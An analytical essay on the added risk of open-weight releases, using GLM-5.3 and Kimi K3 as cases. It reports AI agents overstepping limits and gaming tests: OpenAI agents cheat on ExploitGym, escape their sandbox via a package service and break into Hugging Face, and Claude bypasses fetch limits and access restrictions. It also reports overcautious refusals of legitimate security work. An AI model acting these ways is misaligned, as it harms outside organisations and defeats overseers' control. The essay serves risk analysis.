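Z.ai began a staged release of GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai on safety, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

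For those two weeks GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model. Z.ai could watch how people used it, repair its safeguards or cancel the release. Such a delay is useful if the developer might learn something that would change its mind and is prepared to cancel. It also gives defenders a short head start, about a tenth of the 131-day lag between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. If a security partner finds a flaw in that time, they still have to report it, someone has to write a fix, and users have to install it. Experiments by Ament and colleagues suggest that publishing a fix can help an attacker who has GLM-5.3, at least until users receive the update.

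Outsiders can also use the interval to test the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment on July 23. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and nothing obliged Moonshot to wait for the results.

Moonshot said on October 24 that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and eleven days later it published the weights, which it can't withdraw. Reducing the ability could protect people better than a filter that operators can switch off, provided that further training doesn't easily bring the ability back. But AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so Moonshot either removed fairly little or removed something that those tests don't measure.

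## The arguments for a small and for a large added risk

People who think open weights add little risk usually have ordinary agents in mind, such as one that runs a shop or writes a blog, while those who think they add a lot tend to worry about a rare agent that breaks into a hospital's network. Both groups can be right about their own examples. The total added risk depends largely on how many of the rare agents closed providers would have stopped, and how many of those would have kept running on an open-weight model.

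### The case for a small added risk

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Open-ended agents already run on closed models.
2. The companies that run those models seldom object to a goal because it has no end point.
3. An agent gets its reach from its scaffold and from the accounts and permissions its operator gives it, and an operator can supply these whichever model the agent uses.

An open release therefore adds little, because anyone who wants an open-ended agent can already have one.

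The first premise is true. Anthropic sells an agent that looks through a subscriber's accounts every few hours, and the operator of MJ Rathbun used models from providers. But we can't infer from this how many open-ended agents there would be if every operator had to pay closed-model prices.

Providers seldom object to open-endedness, since none of the three big usage policies forbids it. But a provider that closes an account for spam still stops the agent, even if its goal was open-ended. Marginal risk depends on whether providers stop harmful agents, which they can do without a rule against open-ended goals.

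OpenAI has some striking evidence for the third premise. It tested how often a model working on hacking tasks would attack systems outside its task. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions from one of OpenAI's products instead of the bare setup used for research. The software around a model can evidently matter a great deal. An OpenClaw operator chooses that software whether the agent runs on GPT or GLM, and could give either one similar instructions. (OpenAI tested only its own models, so GLM might respond less well.)

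However, the third premise leaves out the filters on the provider's computers, which customers can't remove. The agent can reach the same systems either way, but nobody outside supervises it when users run the model themselves.

The argument therefore works well for agents that no provider would have stopped, like the 600 in the example of 1,000 operators, but it doesn't address the other 400. Its supporters can add that closed laboratories have also lost control of their own agents, with many examples in 2026.

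### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish, in many thousands of separate actions. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model the agents used, but thought someone might have bypassed a closed model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any.

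Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the break-in separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

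In the ExploitGym test, a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that apply to its customers so it could measure everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They used the service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

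Each ExploitGym task is bounded, since an agent is done once it has the answer. But the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, some of them days earlier. They had read online that the test would also check how they had found it, so they kept going. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the intrusion gained them no points.

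An agent with a bounded goal can behave as if the goal were open-ended if it can't reach the end point, or doesn't realize that it has, and nothing else makes it stop. A strict time limit would have helped. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face detected and contained them without OpenAI's help. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't begin to connect the break-in with its agents until July 20, a day after an alarm about their activity on OpenAI's own systems.

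### What closure prevented

Keeping the weights secret stops outsiders from copying a model, but it did nothing to prevent the intrusion, because an agent does its damage over the network.

Keeping the weights closed made more difference afterwards. OpenAI reports that by July 23 it had shut down all work on the research model's family and restricted access to the weights. On July 29 it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. Even a company that held every copy needed more than a week to find them all. Z.ai could shut down only its own copies of GLM-5.3.

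*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during Anthropic's own tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the misconfigured tests were connected to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

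On October 9, Anthropic reported some milder cases, from both tests and everyday internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
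- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and considers them much less severe than the four break-ins.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It has also built a filter that checks for attempts to escape a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

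A company can do all this quickly when it runs both the model and the tools. It has less control over a customer's agent. For example, an OpenClaw agent's browser runs on the operator's machine, so Anthropic can refuse to serve the model but can't disconnect the browser.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can get out of control without open weights, and that harm is part of the baseline risk that exists with or without an open release. They are much weaker evidence that openness adds no risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. This put the companies in roughly the same position as an operator running an open-weight model at home, except that they had far better records and many more people to investigate.

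The July intrusion gives some idea of what a very capable self-run model might do. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon. It also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they might do worse against a new kind of incident. Even so, a self-run agent has no monitor at all unless its operator sets one up.

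### The case for a large added risk

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The worst agents are the ones a provider would have stopped.
2. Their operators will choose a model that nobody supervises.
3. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can close that route again.

A release can therefore cause a lot of harm through a few agents, even if it makes no difference to the others.

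Looking at typical agents can miss harm caused by a rare few. Suppose 10,000 agents run on closed models and each causes $100 of damage, for a total of $1 million. An open release adds 100 agents, of which 99 cause $100 of damage each and one causes $50 million. The release increases the number of agents by 1% and makes the total damage about 51 times as large. A researcher who examined 100 of the 10,100 agents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the agent that caused the $50 million, and would otherwise conclude that the release had been harmless.

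The extreme agent can account for most of the expected damage even if it is unlikely. If the release had only a one in 1,000 chance of producing it, the expected damage from that agent would be $50,000, still five times as much as the other 99 agents cause together. Anyone can make this sort of calculation come out large by imagining a big enough disaster, so it matters a lot whether the premises are true.

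Some evidence suggests that providers would stop the worst agents. OpenAI refused requests from the hacker in the Unit 42 study and disabled an account it linked to the campaign. OpenAI also says that its customer filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. But GTG-1002 broke into several organizations with Claude's help before Anthropic banned it. Providers are probably best at stopping agents that attack many targets quickly and worst at stopping ones that work slowly, which can also be very harmful.

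The second premise is true of some operators. A criminal who has lost two accounts has a reason to want a model that can't be taken away. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the most damaging attacks may need the best model. The hacker in the Unit 42 study did use an open-weight model, but through DeepSeek's own service instead of running it privately.

The premise that operators want to escape supervision doesn't really fit accidents. The operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun doesn't expect to do anything wrong, but may still choose a self-run model because it is cheap or private, and lose a safeguard they never thought about.

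We can put the first two premises together. Let *q* be the share of extreme agents that closed providers stop before they do serious harm. Let *m* be the share of those stopped agents that switch to an open-weight model and do as much harm there as they would have done on the closed one. If all extreme agents are equally harmful, the release multiplies the harm they do by

1 + *qm* / (1 − *q*).

| Share stopped by closed providers (*q*) | Harm if all of them switch (*m* = 1) | Harm if a quarter switch (*m* = 0.25) |
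|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 5.75 times |

If providers catch a fifth of extreme agents and few of those would switch to an open-weight model, releasing one should change very little. But an open-weight model as good as the closed ones would be alarming if providers catch nearly all extreme agents.

Nobody seems to have measured *q* or *m*. For serious hacking, *q* is probably substantial and rising as filters improve. *m* is harder to guess, but it should be well below 1 for attacks that only the newest models can carry out, and rise as open-weight models catch up. For accidental harm by an agent with an innocent goal, *q* is probably low, since no provider is known to have stopped MJ Rathbun.

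The third premise is right about the weights, but the harm they do need not stay constant. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, and an old model will find fewer flaws to exploit as other organizations do the same. If the harm a published model can do each year falls steadily, halving every year, its total future harm is about 1.4 years' worth at the starting rate. If the harm halves only every five years, the total is about 7.2 years' worth. A closed provider could have stopped the harm after a month by withdrawing the model. How much harm irreversibility adds therefore depends on how fast defenses improve, and many organizations are slow to install fixes.

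The argument for a large added risk is strongest for deliberate, serious attacks that an open-weight model can already carry out. Its supporters can accept that it is weak for the great majority of open-ended agents.

### Loss of control and missing evidence

The July intrusion doesn't fit either argument well, because no operator wanted it. It was a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the intentions of the people responsible for it and they fail to stop it in time.

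Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their November 2026 framework, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has an interest in this choice because it publishes some of the most capable open-weight models. Including loss of control could lead to more testing before each release, or strengthen the case against releasing at all.

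The judgment may still be right, and public evidence so far is consistent with it. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organizations' systems ran on closed models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions another case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

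However, accidents and crimes are also easiest to detect at closed laboratories. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. Self-run models lack such records, so accidents as well as crimes can go unnoticed. Suppose there had been 20 serious accidents with self-run models, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none would have become public is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the absence of public reports would be only weak evidence that no serious accidents had happened.

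An accident that hurts somebody else is easier to discover, but the victim may never learn what caused it. Hugging Face had thousands of records of the attack and still couldn't identify the model. It learned which model was responsible because OpenAI, which was also investigating, came forward. If the agents had belonged to one person with a rented server, the model might never have been identified, and the case would then have counted as evidence for neither side.

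The framework also seems inconsistent here. Its list of possible triggers of harm includes misaligned models and unexpected behavior, and Tse and colleagues write that open weights widen the sources of danger in each of their categories. Its thresholds use an earlier framework's red lines (outcomes that developers must never allow), which cover loss of control.

Nobody seems to know whether open release makes loss of control worse. A catalogue of established risks may reasonably leave this one out, but a developer about to publish weights permanently shouldn't read the omission as an estimate that the added risk is zero. Developers could gather better evidence by watching for problems on comparable closed services and sharing incident reports, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Someone could also run GLM-5.3 on impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, with and without safeguards, and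 count how often it attacks something outside the task.

### Open models in defense

Marginal risk is a net figure, so the harm that an open release prevents is subtracted from the harm it adds. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in it suffered.

Hugging Face first sent its records of the attack to closed models through their APIs. The records contained many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attackers' data or the exposed credentials had to leave the company.

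OpenAI's models, with their safeguards off, attacked Hugging Face, and the safeguards on commercial models then hindered the investigation.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a similar case. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course company Coursera, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security problems in OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had released. Both refused to do the full review, so his team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng campaigns for open models, but there is no reason to doubt his account, and he says security officers at other organizations have complained to him about similar refusals.

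David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued from the Hugging Face case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to get them to everyone. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more restrained and explicitly said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

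GLM-5.2 gave Hugging Face a real but fairly narrow benefit. It helped the company understand the damage sooner, which matters when deciding which passwords to replace, but there is no sign that it kept the agents out. Forlini reports that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis.

Closed providers can also offer much of the same help to defenders they have checked. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, which gives approved defenders wider use of its models. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But most organizations won't have registered before their first serious attack, and some will never want to send a stolen password to another company. For them an open-weight model is clearly better. They could rent the eight-chip server from the earlier example,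 if it could run the model, for about $2,700 a week, which is little compared with the cost of a serious break-in.

Attackers get the same help. OpenWorker's code is public, so anyone could have asked Kimi K3 to search it for flaws. Ng's team gained from looking first, but there must be many small projects where no defender is looking.

The defensive benefit of a new release, like its risk, should be measured against the models already available. If a developer publishes a stronger model next year, its added benefit is only what defenders do with it that they couldn't have done with the old one. That could be a lot if attackers have moved on to stronger models by then. But the developer can't count Hugging Face's July investigation as a benefit of the new model, because Hugging Face already has GLM-5.2 and will keep it.

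### What a recall could reach

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, thinks the incidents call for a much more drastic step, a temporary recall of the agents. He urged the Trump administration to impose one in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), published on October 10, the day after Anthropic's report. He compared the agents to cars with defective brakes and criticized OpenAI and Anthropic by name, but didn't discuss open weights. In November, he added in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) that the issue was whether anyone could control the models and whether companies let them roam the internet, not how powerful they were.

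This fits the third premise of the case for a small added risk, that the danger lies in what an agent can access. But a recall would show the difference between open and closed models more clearly than anything companies have done so far.

The US government can act against closed models. In June it used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak, according to Forlini. OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed releases and paused some training, though Axios observed that neither was stopping.

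If the government ordered a recall, both companies could immediately switch off the agents they sell ready-made. OpenClaw agents would be harder to switch off, because the companies supply only the model. They could stop returning tool calls to customers, but this would also break every agent that fixes a single bug and then stops. They could instead look for accounts that send requests around the clock, though some operators would disguise theirs. They would also have to make exceptions for some systems that run indefinitely, such as Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts every day.

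American companies that host open-weight models could obey the same order. Hosts in other countries might not, and nobody could recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Z.ai, for example, doesn't know who has copies of GLM-5.3, so it couldn't contact them all.

A partial recall might still do some good. In the example of 1,000 operators, an open release left 62,000 agent-days on closed models and 38,000 on the open one. Suppose the government recalls the closed agents before any of them start, and the open model does half as much harm per day. The 400 operators whom closed providers would have refused or stopped all use the open model from the first day. The result depends on what the other 600 do:

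| What the 600 do | Agent-days | Harm, in closed-model agent-days |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | 100,000 | 81,000 |
| Recall, and all of them give up | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Recall, and half switch to the open model | 70,000 | 35,000 |
| Recall, and all of them switch | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Even if everyone switched, the recall would reduce harm because they would all be using a weaker model. This reduction would shrink as open-weight models improved. With an equally good open-weight model, the last row would rise to 100,000, the same harm as with no recall, and no provider would be left to watch the agents. The table also assumes that a weaker model does less harm, which may be wrong for accidents, since a less capable agent can do damage that a better one would avoid.

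Recalling closed agents would also raise the marginal risk of the open release. The release adds the equivalent of 19,000 agent-days without a recall, but between 20,000 and 50,000 with one, because no closed agents remain in the baseline. A government that recalled closed agents would have a stronger reason to restrict the next open release, and would need to decide before the developer published the weights.
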